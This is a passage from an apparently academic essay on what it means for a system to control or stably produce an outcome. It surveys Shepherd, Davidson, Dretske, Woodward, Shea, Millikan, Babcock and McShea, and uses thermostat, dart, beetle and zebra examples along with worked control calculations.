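None of these is Bill's real or total degree of control. Shepherd thinks people don't mean anything precise when they say one player simply has more control than another. A player's degree of control also depends on which circumstances vary. A pub player may do well with his own darts in his own pub and much worse elsewhere, while a professional does well almost anywhere. To find out how much of a player's inaccuracy has internal causes, one can keep the surroundings the same and vary only factors like fatigue and attention, or compare throws made with and without fear or another interfering motive. Shepherd's example is a basketball player who normally makes 91% of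 his free throws but misses when the game depends on it.

For some comparisons, Shepherd replaces the intention with a goal. When a professional darts player and an amateur both intend to hit the triple twenty, the professional probably has a more detailed plan, so their intentions differ somewhat. Measuring only how often each achieves the shared goal of hitting the triple twenty when they try makes the comparison fair and gives the professional credit for the better plan.

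Very little of this measurement depends on representation. A thermostat that keeps a room within half a degree of 20 °C on 95 out of 100 winter nights has a success rate of 0.95, far better than Bill's at hitting the bullseye. If a marble were flicked 100 times and always returned to the bottom of its bowl, it would have perfect control as measured by success rate alone.

Shepherd avoids this result because a marble has no intention or desire and isn't trying to do anything. In his account, representation determines whose behaviour to measure and what counts as success, and the success rate then measures control. But an account could exclude the marble for other reasons, for example because it has no sensor and no separate link from an error to a correction. Shepherd's examples show that a lucky success is not an exercise of control, but they don't show that the controller must represent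 the standard of success.

Gentry tries to extend Shepherd's account to artefacts by replacing the intention with "a goal (or derived intention)". The behaviour must still approximate the goal's representational content. An autofocus system could meet this condition if the goal's content came from the designer or the photographer. But then the condition would require only that somebody represent the outcome, which is much weaker than requiring the controller to represent it.

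### A dispute about facts or about a word

Engineers define a control system as one that keeps a variable at or near a reference value despite influences that would otherwise change it. This definition does not include wants or intentions. The system needs a way to sense the variable, actions that affect it, and a rule for choosing actions that bring it closer to the reference value. A thermostat has all of these, as does a person keeping their balance on a moving bus.

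The engineering definition and Shepherd's agree about many cases. Under both, the driver is in control, the marble isn't, and Frankie doesn't have much control over his home run. They disagree about the thermostat, unless its setting represents a temperature. They also seem to disagree about Bill's dart, which nobody can correct after he releases it. An engineer might say that Bill controls his arm during the throw, and perhaps that he controls a series of throws if he aims lower after throwing too high. Under Shepherd's definition, Bill has some control over where even a single dart lands.

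The disagreement about the dart seems to be mostly about the word "control". Everyone accepts that Bill's skill affects where the dart will land and that he can't steer it in flight. The gunner in Dennett's lecture is a similar case. We can say that a good gunner controls where the shell lands, or that control ends when the shell leaves the barrel, as long as we make clear which sense we mean.

People may agree about everything a thermostat's setting does and still disagree about whether it represents 20 °C, even though that sounds like a factual question. The setting affects the heater in one way, through the comparator. If someone cuts the wire to the heater, the resident might shut the window or call an electrician, but the thermostat does neither. The resident might also plan for next winter or decide that a cooler room would be healthier. A definition of control that required representation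 might be a way of marking the real difference between a state that affects one switch and a state that can guide many different actions, including new ones.

An engineer could add a second heater and a window motor to a thermostat and connect both to the same setting. The setting would then guide more actions, but it would not obviously have begun to represent a temperature. Describing the system's range of actions is clearer than arguing about when what it does counts as "control".

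The definitions also serve different purposes. Shepherd studies control because he thinks nothing can be an agent, or act intentionally or responsibly, without some degree of it, so it makes sense for him to start with intentions. An engineer who wants to keep a room warm does not need to know whether the heater is responsible for anything. Gentry distinguishes a "thick" notion of control, which has moral, legal or epistemic implications, from a "thin" one, which has none, and does not choose between them. Choosing seems unnecessary as long as nobody treats evidence of thin control, such as a stable temperature, as proof of thick control.

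The argument from absent goals concerns what an explanation must include, not just which words to use. An explanation of the search for Vulcan must include what the astronomers had in mind, because otherwise it would not distinguish that search from one for a comet in the same part of the sky. By contrast, two people who disagree about whether to call a thermostat a controller can still give the same complete explanation of why the room is warm.

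## How a represented purpose can cause an outcome to be stable

The astronomers who searched for Vulcan had that planet in mind, but a person can have something in mind while acting without acting because of it. A resident may want a cooler room and know that opening the window would cool it, but open the window only to call to a friend in the street. The room then gets cooler, but not because the resident wanted it to.

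A representation can also affect an outcome in a way that doesn't depend on its content. Someone might stop a draught by wedging a folded note that reads "20 °C" into a loose window frame. The note helps to keep the room at 20 °C, but a blank piece of paper would work just as well. So a represented aim explains a stable outcome only if it helps cause the stability and does so because of its content.

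### Reasons as causes

In the 1950s and early 1960s, many philosophers denied that a person's reasons could cause what the person did. Davidson argued against them in a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He took a reason to consist of a favourable attitude toward actions of some kind, such as a desire or a sense of duty, and a belief that a particular action is of that kind. Together these show what the agent saw in the action. But someone can have the attitude and the belief and perform the action for a different reason, like the resident calling to a friend. Davidson thought that a person acts for a reason only if that reason causes the action. He challenged his opponents to explain in any other way what "because" means when we say that a man exercised because he wanted to lose weight.

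One objection was that wants and beliefs are states, whereas causes are events. Davidson replied that people often name states as causes, as when they say that a plate broke because it had a crack. Something must still happen to the plate, such as a knock, and for an action this event may be the agent noticing something. A driver who wants to arrive safely has this purpose for the whole journey, and signals when he notices his turn coming up. According to Davidson, fairly fixed purposes and habits direct an activity like driving, while a steady flow of information lets the person adjust to changes. A lasting purpose can therefore help to keep a car on its route without the driver making a new decision at every bend.

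Another objection was that causes require laws, and no strict law connects wanting to arrive safely with signalling. Davidson answered that we can be certain a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows will break which windows. Some law must cover the two events, but it may describe them in different terms, which for actions, he suggested, might be neurological or chemical. This protects the claim that reasons are causes, but if the law is stated only in terms of neurons, it is unclear what the content of the driver's aim contributes.

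### When an aim produces its outcome by accident

An aim can also cause the intended outcome in the wrong way, which philosophers call deviant causation. Shepherd borrows an example from Alfred Mele, in which a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks the glass over. His intention causes the outcome he intended, but he does not knock over the glass intentionally.

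Davidson describes a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope. He knows that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. In another case, which Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death.

The philosopher David Armstrong tried to exclude such cases by requiring events to follow, at least roughly, the sequence in the agent's practical reasoning. This excludes the case of the pigs, because the gunman expected the bullet to kill his victim. It is less effective in the climber's case, where the deviation occurs earlier, between the thought and the movement of his hand. Davidson despaired of saying exactly how attitudes must cause an action for it to count as intentional.

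Shepherd measures control by the rate of success across varied circumstances, which suggests a solution. In his view, behaviour is non-deviantly caused if it meets two conditions. It must match the agent's plan about as well as the agent's behaviour normally does across a large and sensibly chosen set of circumstances. It must also result from the causal pathways that normally produce the agent's successes in those circumstances.

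If the glass had stood ten centimetres further to the left, a man knocking it over on purpose would have reached further left, but a tremor would have shaken his hand in much the same place. Across a hundred positions of the glass, the tremor would seldom knock it over. A golfer whose ball reaches the fairway by bouncing off a tree fails the test for the same reason.

Ordinary successes also involve some luck, which Shepherd has to allow for. He describes a basketball player, Dwight, who makes half of his free throws. Suppose the same kind of process produces two throws, and only random variation makes one go in and the other miss. Shepherd thinks Dwight exercised the same degree of control in both, because control depends on the process's tendency to succeed rather than on the result of a single throw.

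An outcome that has survived many disturbances has already passed something like Shepherd's test, so it is less likely to be a fluke. But a reliable process can still bypass the agent's plan. Suppose a woman wants her room to stay at 20 °C and worries whenever it gets colder. Worrying makes her pace, and a heater she doesn't know about runs whenever it detects movement. On colder nights she paces more, so the heater runs longer and the room stays near 20 °C all winter.

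Shepherd can deny that she heats the room intentionally, because he measures success only in circumstances where the agent tries to carry out the intention, and her pacing is not an attempt to heat anything. But then the requirement of trying excludes the case, not the requirement of reliability. Her wish still seems to cause the stable temperature, and to do so because of its content. If she came to prefer 17 °C, she would start worrying later and the room would settle lower. So a represented aim can cause stability that the agent doesn't produce intentionally, and the conditions for intentional action are stricter than the report's question about stability requires.

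### What learning can do for content

The philosopher Fred Dretske, quoted in *It Is What You Think*, illustrated the apparent irrelevance of content with a brick. When a brick breaks a window, its weight and speed matter, but it makes no difference that it was made in Hoboken. Similarly, a brain state's electrical and chemical properties might produce all of its effects, with no contribution from what the state is about. *How Does Mind Matter?* calls this the content causation problem.

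Dretske's answer in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) starts from two ways of asking why something happened. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, by Lockery and Stich (1989), illustrates them with a garage door that opens whenever the day gets warm. The rising temperature bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. Dretske calls the temperature the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever led someone to connect the thermostat to the door. Perhaps the owner wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did it as a joke. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* draws the same distinction for a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

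Dretske claimed that content explains behaviour as a structuring cause. His main example is a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. C is the brain state that occurs in the rat when the light is on, and M is the movement that presses the lever. At first C does not cause M. The rat happens to press the lever a few times while the light is on and gets food, and gradually C comes to cause M.

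The connection forms because C indicates that the light is on, meaning that C reliably occurs when it is. A brain state that occurred at random would not have gained control of the paw, because pressing the lever at random times seldom brings food. Once C has gained control for this reason, it has the function of indicating the light. Dretske held that C then represents the light, and can misrepresent it if something else sets C off. The nerve signals trigger each press, but they lead to pressing rather than scratching or sitting still because of what C indicated.

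In this example, C represents the surroundings, not the target, which enters through the reward. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains that Dretske identified a basic desire for some reward with the tendency to form a link like the one between C and M when the movement produces that reward. On this account, a rat's desire for food is a readiness to be rewired by food. The desire therefore helps explain why the rat reliably gets fed, but it is less clear that such a readiness represents food as an outcome to bring about.

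Lockery and Stich found that Dretske's sketch fits well with what neurobiologists know about conditioning, especially the kind Pavlov studied in dogs, but they doubted that it fits human thought. Ludwig gave several reasons for such doubts. We would still explain a person's actions by citing their reasons if they had come into existence five minutes ago and had no history of learning. Dretske's account also seems to tie each belief to one kind of movement, but someone who believes you have insulted them might insult you back, hit you, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want.

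Ludwig's deepest objection is that C's content arrives too late to explain why C came to cause M. On Dretske's account, C gets its content only once it has come to cause M because of what it indicates. The explanation is therefore the earlier fact that C indicated the light. A defender could say that mentioning the content is a way of pointing to that earlier fact, but Ludwig replied that it is then mysterious why we don't mention the fact directly.

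The timing objection seems correct about the first connection between C and M, but less damaging than Ludwig suggests. A defender can concede that full content does not cause the first link and still hold that the light, through what C indicated, explains why the rat's brain has this structure. The theory would then explain how meaning and wiring arise together, but it would not show that the meaning makes a further difference on any particular lever press. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports this as a common criticism. Dretske explained why one type of state causes one type of movement, but his critics wanted to know how content contributes to each movement.

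*How Does Mind Matter?* looks for a solution in an unpopular theory of content, which holds that a representation has content because it resembles what it represents. The strip in a thermostat bends by an amount that matches the temperature, which is why it can operate a switch. A strip that warmed up without changing shape would respond to the temperature just as reliably but couldn't operate the switch. This theory has an advantage over Dretske's because the resemblance exists while the device is working. But it applies most directly to the sensor, which represents the current temperature. It is harder to say what a representation of the target resembles before the target has been reached.

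### Changing the target to see what moves

The objection that physical states alone cause the outcome assumes that we can tell which properties are causes. The best-known account of how to tell comes from the philosopher James Woodward. Roughly, it holds that one thing causes another if changing the first, while holding other relevant causes fixed, would change the second. We can therefore test whether a represented target causes a stable outcome by changing only the target and seeing whether the outcome moves to the new one.

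A thermostat shows what this test can and cannot establish. If the electronic thermostat that uses a tenth of a volt for each degree has an integral controller, the room reaches the target exactly. With the dial at 2.0 volts, the room settles at 20 °C. Three further changes have different results.

| Change | Dial signal | Sensor signal per degree | Room settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the dial up | 2.3 volts | 0.1 volts | 23 °C |
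| Double the voltages of both dial and sensor | 4.0 volts | 0.2 volts | 20 °C |
| Double the voltage of the sensor only | 2.0 volts | 0.2 volts | 10 °C |

The dial's voltage is a cause of the room's temperature, but where the temperature settles depends on the relation between the dial's signal and the sensor's. The voltage can double without changing the temperature, and the room can cool by ten degrees even if the voltage stays the same. We can't tell from the test whether the dial still represents 20 °C in the last row because, as with the badly fitted knob, the circuit doesn't determine which temperature a voltage stands for.

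This matters for any theory that makes content depend on history. Imagine two physically identical thermostats in identical rooms, one made in a factory and one formed by accident. If only the factory-made thermostat represents a temperature, that difference in content has no effect on either room. But the intervention test supports Dretske more if we apply it during learning. If an experimenter gives food whether or not the light is on, C does not gain its special control over the lever. What C indicated was therefore a cause of the wiring, even if a historical fact does not help cause a later movement.

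Critics of this approach point out that nobody can change what a brain state represents while holding the whole brain and its surroundings fixed. "The rest" that is held fixed must therefore exclude the physical state that makes up the representation. This exception is reasonable, because we say that a room's temperature caused the thermostat to switch even though nobody could change the temperature while keeping the motion of every molecule the same.

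In a 2008 essay on mental causation, Woodward applied the idea to experiments in which researchers recorded signals from a monkey's brain and worked out which target it intended to reach for. Different patterns of neural firing can correspond to the same intended target. If one of these patterns had occurred instead of another, the monkey would still have reached for the same place, but a different intended target would have changed the reach. The intended target therefore explains why the hand went there better than the exact pattern of firing does. The neurons still produce the movement, but this does not rule out the intended target as a cause, because which target the monkey intends is a fact about its neurons that affects where the hand goes.

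### Outcomes that past success has stabilised

Shea (2018) points out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that even if scientists could identify the neural causes of behaviour, they would understand why that neural activity produces this kind of behaviour only by knowing what the activity represents. A neural explanation can trace how certain cells move an animal's legs. To explain why the animal gets home from many different starting points, one also needs to know how those cells' activity relates to where home is.

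Shea first identifies the outcomes that such explanations are for, which he calls task functions. A system must produce the outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. There must also be a reason why the system produces it. An engineer may have designed the system to do so, or a process may have stabilised the outcome in one of three ways:

- Producing the outcome contributed to the evolutionary success of earlier systems of the same kind.
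- Producing it led the system, through learning, to go on producing it.
- Producing it helped an organism to persist.

A honeybee's dance meets both requirements. Bees perform it in many circumstances, and hives whose bees danced gathered more nectar. A marble in a bowl settles at the bottom from a range of starting points, but normally nothing has stabilised or designed this behaviour, so it has no task function. A thermostat has a task function because somebody designed it.

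A system can have a task function without representing anything. To identify representations, Shea looks for internal states whose relations to the surroundings help to explain how the system performs the task. The relation may be a correlation, like the one between C and the light, or a correspondence of structure. For example, cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, respond to particular places, and the relations between these cells correspond to the layout of the places. If the rat uses this correspondence to choose a route, its brain represents the layout. The accuracy of that representation then helps to explain whether the rat arrives or gets lost.

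Shea's account is well suited to explaining stability, because a robust outcome is one that survives changes in circumstances. It also partly avoids the timing problem, because past success explains why the system has states that relate usefully to the world, and that relation explains how the system succeeds now. Ludwig's person who is five minutes old remains a difficulty. Shea accepts that the internal states of a creature that formed by accident have no task functions at first, though they can get them once the creature starts to learn or keep itself alive.

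Shea's account is also limited as an explanation of ordinary purposes, because it sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states and concentrates on simpler representations, such as those that adjust a person's steps on a crowded pavement. It may show how the brain's representation of a target can explain where a reaching hand ends up, but it does not yet show how a resident's wish for a warm house can explain the house's temperature. Shea also distinguishes descriptive representations, which present something as being so, from directive ones, which present something to be brought about. The rat's map is descriptive, so finding it does not show that the rat's brain also represents a destination.

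### Aims that stand by

All of these accounts fit an aim that produces corrections, but Harry Frankfurt's *The Problem of Action* (1978) describes a driver whose aim produces none. Her car is coasting downhill under gravity, and she is satisfied with its speed and direction, so she never brakes or turns the wheel. Frankfurt held that she still guides the car's movement, because she is prepared to intervene if necessary and is in a position to do so more or less effectively. He used the case against causal theories of action like Davidson's, which explain what makes something an action by the events before it. He thought what matters is whether the person guides the movement while it is happening.

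Whether the driver's aim causes the car's course depends on what we compare the aim with. If she had dozed off on this straight stretch, the car would have taken the same course, but if she had decided to stop at a farm halfway down, it would have stopped there. On Woodward's account, the car's course depends on her aim because at least one change to the aim would have changed the course, although someone who thinks that a cause must push or pull its effect will say that the aim did nothing.

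Now suppose that another driver has the same aim, but her brakes and steering have failed without her noticing. On a calm afternoon, her car follows the same course as the first, and she may feel just as much in control. But a change of aim would not stop her car at the farm, and a gust of wind could put it in a ditch. Only the first car's course is stable against gusts. Stability includes what would happen if something disturbed the outcome, so an aim can be a cause of stability even when no correction is needed, just as a sprinkler system makes a building safer from fire without ever having sprayed water.

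Philip Pettit made a related point about social institutions in *Functional Explanation and Virtual Selection* (1996). Critics of functional explanation had argued that a benefit cannot explain an institution unless some mechanism connects the two. Pettit agreed that such a mechanism is needed to explain why the institution exists. But he argued that a benefit can explain why an institution is resilient, even if the benefit had no part in producing it. He has illustrated such standby causes with a ball that rolls in a straight line between posts. The posts would return the ball to its line if something knocked it off course, but they have no effect on it otherwise.

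Suppose some neighbours eat together every Friday because they like the food. The dinners also keep them on good terms, though none of them has noticed. If the cook moved away and the dinners stopped, the neighbours would start to quarrel, realise what the dinners had done for them and start holding them again. Pettit calls this virtual selection, because it would happen only if something threatened the pattern. The dinners' effect on the neighbours' relations explains why the dinners would resume after the cook left, but not why they began or why the neighbours ate together last Friday.

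The dinners are resilient now because the neighbours want to get along. This wish hasn't yet affected the dinners, just as the first driver's aim hasn't yet moved the wheel. The resilience doesn't show that the neighbours started the dinners in order to get along. Evidence that an aim would restore an outcome therefore supports a claim about what makes the outcome stable, but doesn't establish how the outcome began.

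### Goals that explain without being causes

Some philosophers of biology accept that goals explain what organisms do, but deny that goals cause anything. This view is associated with Denis Walsh, and Fulda's ecological account of bacteria takes the same approach. Walsh's argument relies on two kinds of dependence. A room's temperature depends on the heater, because changing the heater's output would change the temperature. In a goal-directed system, the means also depend on the goal. If the resident of a stuffy room had wanted it hotter, they would have left the window shut. Walsh thinks this second kind of dependence is also explanatory, but can't be causal, because it runs from an outcome to what brings it about.

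An opponent can ask how anyone would change the goal. For the resident, they would have to change what the resident wants, which is a present state that can have effects in the usual way. To make a bacterium pursue a different chemical, they would have to alter its receptors or the reactions inside the cell. In both cases, what they change exists before the behaviour, so it would count as a cause under the intervention test. Walsh's supporters could answer that the bacterium's goal is not identical to any one of these parts, since many different internal changes could give it the same new goal. This is a good reason to describe the whole organism, but a property of a whole organism can still be a cause.

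The ecological account treats agency as a fact that biologists can observe. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, is sympathetic to this account but thinks it risks leaving unclear when explanations by goals apply. Nahas tries to say more about agency by describing agents as systems that pursue a particular way of life, which they realise through many goal-directed activities over their life cycle.

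A similar dispute exists about human action. According to Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Scott Sehon holds that everyday explanations of what people do are teleological and not causal. Stoutland replies that many are causal, though in a different sense from explanations in physical science. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, believes that Sehon and others have met Davidson's challenge by explaining "because" without causes, but offers another argument that reasons are causes. People often do what they have reason to do, which is easy to explain if their reasons cause their actions and would otherwise be a staggering coincidence. The argument seems even stronger for stable outcomes. If a resident's wishes had no influence on the window, it would be very surprising for the room to suit those wishes all summer.

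Equilibrium explanation is the best comparison for Walsh's view, because it also accounts for an outcome without identifying the events that led to it. The philosopher Elliott Sober described it in 1983, using R. A. Fisher's explanation of why many species have about as many males as females. Suppose that a population of 100 males and 200 females produces 600 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average six offspring each and the females three. Parents who tend to have sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and this tendency will spread until males are no longer scarce. If females were scarce, a tendency to have daughters would spread instead. Sober argued that this explanation is not causal, because it shows that the population would have reached the same ratio under many possible histories.

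Nothing in Fisher's explanation represents an equal ratio or pursues it as a goal. The marble's behavior also has an equilibrium explanation, since the shape of the bowl explains why the marble ends up at the bottom from any starting point. So if goals explain outcomes in a special way, they must do more than show that many routes would have led to the same outcome. A goal also explains the steps toward it. The resident opens the window because this will cool the room, and would leave it shut if they learned that the air outside was hotter. The marble, by contrast, rolls down whatever slope it is on, even if the slope leads into a dent halfway down the bowl.

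Equilibrium explanations also probably involve causes. If raising a son took twice as much of the parents' resources as raising a daughter, Fisher's reasoning would predict half as many sons as daughters. The ratio thus depends on the resources needed to raise a son in the way the intervention test requires, although the explanation leaves out the particular births and deaths that produced the ratio. The resident's goal may work in the same way. "They opened the window to cool the room" leaves out nearly everything that happened in the resident's brain and arm, but it would be false if the wish for a cooler room had made no difference to what the hand did.

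## Stable outcomes whose target nobody represents

In Fisher's explanation, the numbers of males and females stay roughly equal although no animal aims at this. Many other outcomes are stable at a value that nothing represents. Natural selection can preserve a trait that nobody designed, an animal's surroundings can keep it on course, and two devices can hold a room at a temperature that neither is set to. It is harder to say whether these outcomes are purposes, or whether anything controls them.

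### Things that are there because of what they do

In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a formula for functions that does not mention minds. A thing X has the function Z if

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but animals have hearts only because hearts pump blood, so on Wright's formula pumping is a function of the heart and thumping is not. The formula also covers artefacts such as a thermostat, which is on the wall because it keeps the room warm. According to Godfrey-Smith's *Functions* (1993), Wright's article changed the direction of the debate, and much of the later literature refined his idea, even where the writers denied doing so.

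The idea needed refining because the formula counts too many effects as functions. In 1976, Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a hose carrying chlorine gas. The gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a consequence of the leak, so by the formula, releasing gas is the leak's function. If everyone who came to mend the hose also passed out, the leak would even be a stable outcome, but it would still have no purpose.

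The selected-effect theory of function excludes the leak by specifying what "because" means. In *Functions as Selected Effects*, Neander identifies a trait's proper function with the effect for which natural selection selected it. Garson gives the example that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. On this theory, that means earlier zebras' stripes deterred flies, which helped those zebras leave striped descendants. The leak has no such ancestry, since it is a single leak that lasted rather than a copy of earlier leaks that released gas.

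Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) defended a broader version. In her theory, a thing has a function if it is a copy of earlier things and exists because of what they did. This can be true of customs and words as well as organs. A thing can also derive a function from whatever produced it. A can opener built on a new principle copies no earlier can opener, but its function is still to open cans, even if it never opens one.

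Millikan denied that her analysis of function overlapped with Wright's at all. She read Wright's "because" as referring to what a thing does now, and thought he had not explained how a present effect could cause the thing to be there already.

### How selection keeps a trait stable

A simple model shows how selection can offset a disturbance. Suppose that each foal inherits its coat from one parent, but a mutation leaves 1 in 1,000 foals of striped parents without stripes. Flies bite plain zebras more, so plain zebras leave 10% fewer offspring. Plain coats will settle at 1% of the herd, because at that level selection removes them as fast as mutations add them. If the flies died out, nothing would offset the mutations, and after 1,000 generations only about 36% of the herd would have stripes.

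Selection regulates how common stripes are, although nothing represents 99% as a target. Like the Watt governor, it has no separate set point. Insect repellent would break the connection between a zebra's coat and how many foals it has, much as disconnecting the governor breaks the connection between the engine and the valve. But selection acts only on the herd, over generations, and does not restore any particular zebra's stripes.

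Suppose selection keeps the share of striped zebras in a herd stable at 99%. Even if we call this control, the selected-effect theory gives the stable percentage no purpose, although it does give the stripes one, which is to deter flies.

### Failure and normal conditions

History can also help us choose the circumstances in which a system has to succeed, a problem the behavioural tests left open. Millikan's example is a mouse that tends to escape from cats, but not under water, without oxygen or just after swallowing cyanide. We can't exclude these cases by requiring that the mouse be working properly, because that already assumes a purpose. We can't use average conditions either. If someone threw every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space, the average conditions for mice would be those of space, where Amos's main disposition would be to explode.

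Millikan suggests that the relevant conditions are those in which such behaviour helped mice survive in the past. This would let a defender of the behavioural tests choose the cases without already having a goal in mind. However, a test that depends on a species' history is no longer purely behavioural, and it cannot apply to anything without such a history.

Millikan accepts that consequence. If an exact double of a person formed by accident, its heart would pump blood but would not be for pumping blood, just as fool's gold looks like gold without being gold. She adds that nothing so complicated has ever formed without the right history. Her reply seems fair for a theory of what functions actually are. She compares the theory to the discovery that water is H₂O, which did not require people to have had hydrogen in mind when they spoke of water. In the same way, William Harvey could discover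 the function of the heart without knowing about natural selection. Neander also defended the theory but thought Millikan was wrong to reject the analysis of ordinary concepts.

The theory also separates having a function from merely contributing to a stable outcome. Clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, and their rain keeps the soil moist enough for plants, but Millikan denies that clouds have a purpose. Unlike a diseased heart that cannot pump, a cloud that gives no rain is not defective.

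### When a behaviour's function is not its goal

Some dung beetles make a ball of dung and roll it away from the pile in a straight line. Other beetles at the pile may try to steal the ball, so the function of rolling it straight is presumably to get it away quickly. But the behaviour itself seems to correct for departures from the straight line. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea quote researchers who report that a beetle keeps to its course over stones, through bushes and across an experimenter's hand.

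If an experimenter turns a dung beetle aside as it rolls its ball, the beetle returns to its heading. It also rolls the ball in a straight line in an arena with no rivals to steal it. So if a goal is whatever the behaviour restores after a disturbance, the beetle's goal is a constant heading, and the function of its behaviour is to avoid theft. Rolling can have that function even if the beetle doesn't represent thieves. This leaves open whether the beetle represents its heading.

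### Guidance from the surroundings

The philosopher Babcock and the biologist McShea think the beetle's guidance comes from outside it. In their field theory, a field is a large physical structure that surrounds a smaller thing and directs it. Because the field is present wherever the smaller thing goes, it can direct that thing from many starting points and return it to its path after a disturbance. The field for a homing torpedo is the sound that spreads from the target ship. For a dung beetle, it may be polarised light from the sky or the band of the Milky Way, depending on the species.

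They argue that no internal mechanism could do this well by itself. If a beetle followed an inborn map, any difference between the map and the ground could send it the wrong way. If it followed an inborn sequence of steps, a single knock could ruin the rest of the journey. In 2013 experiments, researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, and the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile.

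*Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) makes the same comparison with watches. An old mechanical watch that runs slow stays slow until someone resets it. A modern watch that receives signals from a phone can correct itself anywhere within the signal's range.

The experiment with the shields shows that the beetle needs the sky, but not that the sky supplies its target. Beetles leaving the same pile under the same sky can set off in different directions. Babcock and McShea themselves mention neurons whose activity correlates with "celestial snapshots". If the beetle stores a snapshot of the sky when it sets off and later turns until the sky matches, the snapshot is a good candidate for a represented heading. The sky, like a compass, would help the beetle keep its heading without determining what that heading is.

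Plants raise a similar difficulty, because shoots grow up and roots grow down in the same gravitational field. Babcock and McShea accept that whether something is goal-directed depends on its internal mechanisms as well as the field it is in. But shoots and roots suggest that the mechanisms also help determine what the goal is.

A developing embryo is probably a better example of guidance without a represented target. In an early fruit fly embryo, gradients of messenger RNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions, run the length of the body and help determine where the head and limbs will form. Each cell can respond to the concentration around it without containing information about its place in the whole embryo. The cells make the molecules, but the pattern that directs the cells is much larger than any one of them.

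### The marble again

Field theory counts the marble in its bowl as goal-directed. McShea and Babcock say gravity guides a ball to the bottom of a bowl persistently and from many starting points, though they consider the ball goal-directed only to a low degree. A beetle is more goal-directed because it has many systems nested inside one another and many others working in parallel.

One problem is that the marble returns to the bottom of the bowl only because of the bowl's shape. Gravity pulls the marble just as hard on a desk, where it might roll off the edge. McShea and Babcock could reply that gravity and the bowl together form the field, since both are larger than the marble and surround it. But then nearly any container would count as guiding its contents toward a goal.

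Grading goal-directedness by complexity does not obviously help. Bedau's complicated pendulum has far more kinds of parts than an ordinary one but seems no more goal-directed. McShea and Babcock could say that its parts are not nested in the right way, but they would have to explain why nesting matters when other kinds of complexity do not.

Requiring that failure be possible doesn't exclude the marble either. Babcock and McShea (2023) say in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* that we can describe a lion as trying to catch a gazelle only because the lion might fail. A marble might also get stuck on the way down, though that is not failure in Millikan's sense of falling short of what a thing is for.

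McShea and Babcock see an advantage in including such simple cases, because biologists could then study how complex goal-directedness developed from simpler forms when life began. This is a good reason to study what marbles and organisms have in common, but biologists could study the same continuity under another name, without saying that the marble has a goal.

### Agency as control from inside

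Babcock and McShea count something with a goal as an agent only if it directs itself, which requires the guiding field and the thing it guides to be parts of the same system. When a rip current carries a swimmer away from the shore, the current directs the movement. When a swimmer leaves the shore to escape noisy children, the wish for quiet directs the movement, and that wish is part of the swimmer. They suggest that a wish may literally be a field of activity in the brain that surrounds the smaller centres controlling movement, but they admit that this is speculative and lacks positive evidence.

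"Control" here has a weak sense, which Dennett attributed to the psychologist B. F. Skinner. A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. A needs no wish or intention. A bacterium controls its flagellum in this sense, and a hurricane has some agency because its rotation directs the eye inside it.

The account oddly implies that a bacterium in a food gradient has less agency than one outside it, because the gradient partly directs its movement. Likewise, a beetle that wanders aimlessly with its eyes covered has more agency than one that can see the sky. Babcock and McShea accept this and say that organisms do best when they give up some agency to their surroundings, since a bacterium outside the gradient controls its own movement entirely but eventually starves.

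This usage is consistent, but it makes "control" mean nearly the opposite of regulation. In Skinner's sense, the weather controls a good heater's output but has little control over the room's temperature. Blindfolding a beetle may make its movements depend more on its own brain, but the beetle can no longer hold a course. Babcock and McShea usefully describe how much of a system's behaviour originates inside it, but someone who asks whether the beetle controls its direction usually wants to know whether it can correct an error.

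### Two thermostats in one room

Conflict can produce a stable outcome in a different way. Suppose that two people share a room, and each has a unit that can both heat and cool. One person sets a unit with a gain of 100 to 18 °C, and the other sets a unit with a gain of 300 to 22 °C. With T as the room's temperature and T_out as the temperature outside,

T = T_out + 100(18 − T) + 300(22 − T),

and therefore

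T = (8400 + T_out)/401.

| Outside | Room settles at | Unit set to 18 °C | Unit set to 22 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 20.96 °C | cools by 296 degrees | heats by 312 degrees |
| −5 °C | 20.94 °C | cools by 294 degrees | heats by 319 degrees |

When it gets ten degrees colder outside, the room cools by only about 0.02 degrees, compared with 0.2 degrees for the single heater with a gain of 50. One unit with a gain of 400 and a set point of 21 °C would hold the room at exactly the same temperatures. But neither dial is set to 21 °C, and neither unit compares the temperature with that value, which is only the average of the two settings, weighted by the gains. A researcher who disturbed the room and applied Powers's test would still conclude that something was keeping it at about 21 °C.

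Powers wrote in a passage on the blog New Savanna (2013) that when two systems try to hold one quantity at different values, one can eliminate its error only if the other has an error. He thought that the better the systems were, the more violent the conflict would be. Integral controllers behave as he expected. If each unit adds half of its own error to its stored output every hour, the room settles at 20 °C, halfway between the settings. But each unit is still two degrees from its target, so every hour one increases its heating by a degree and the other increases its cooling by a degree, while the room stays at 20 °C.

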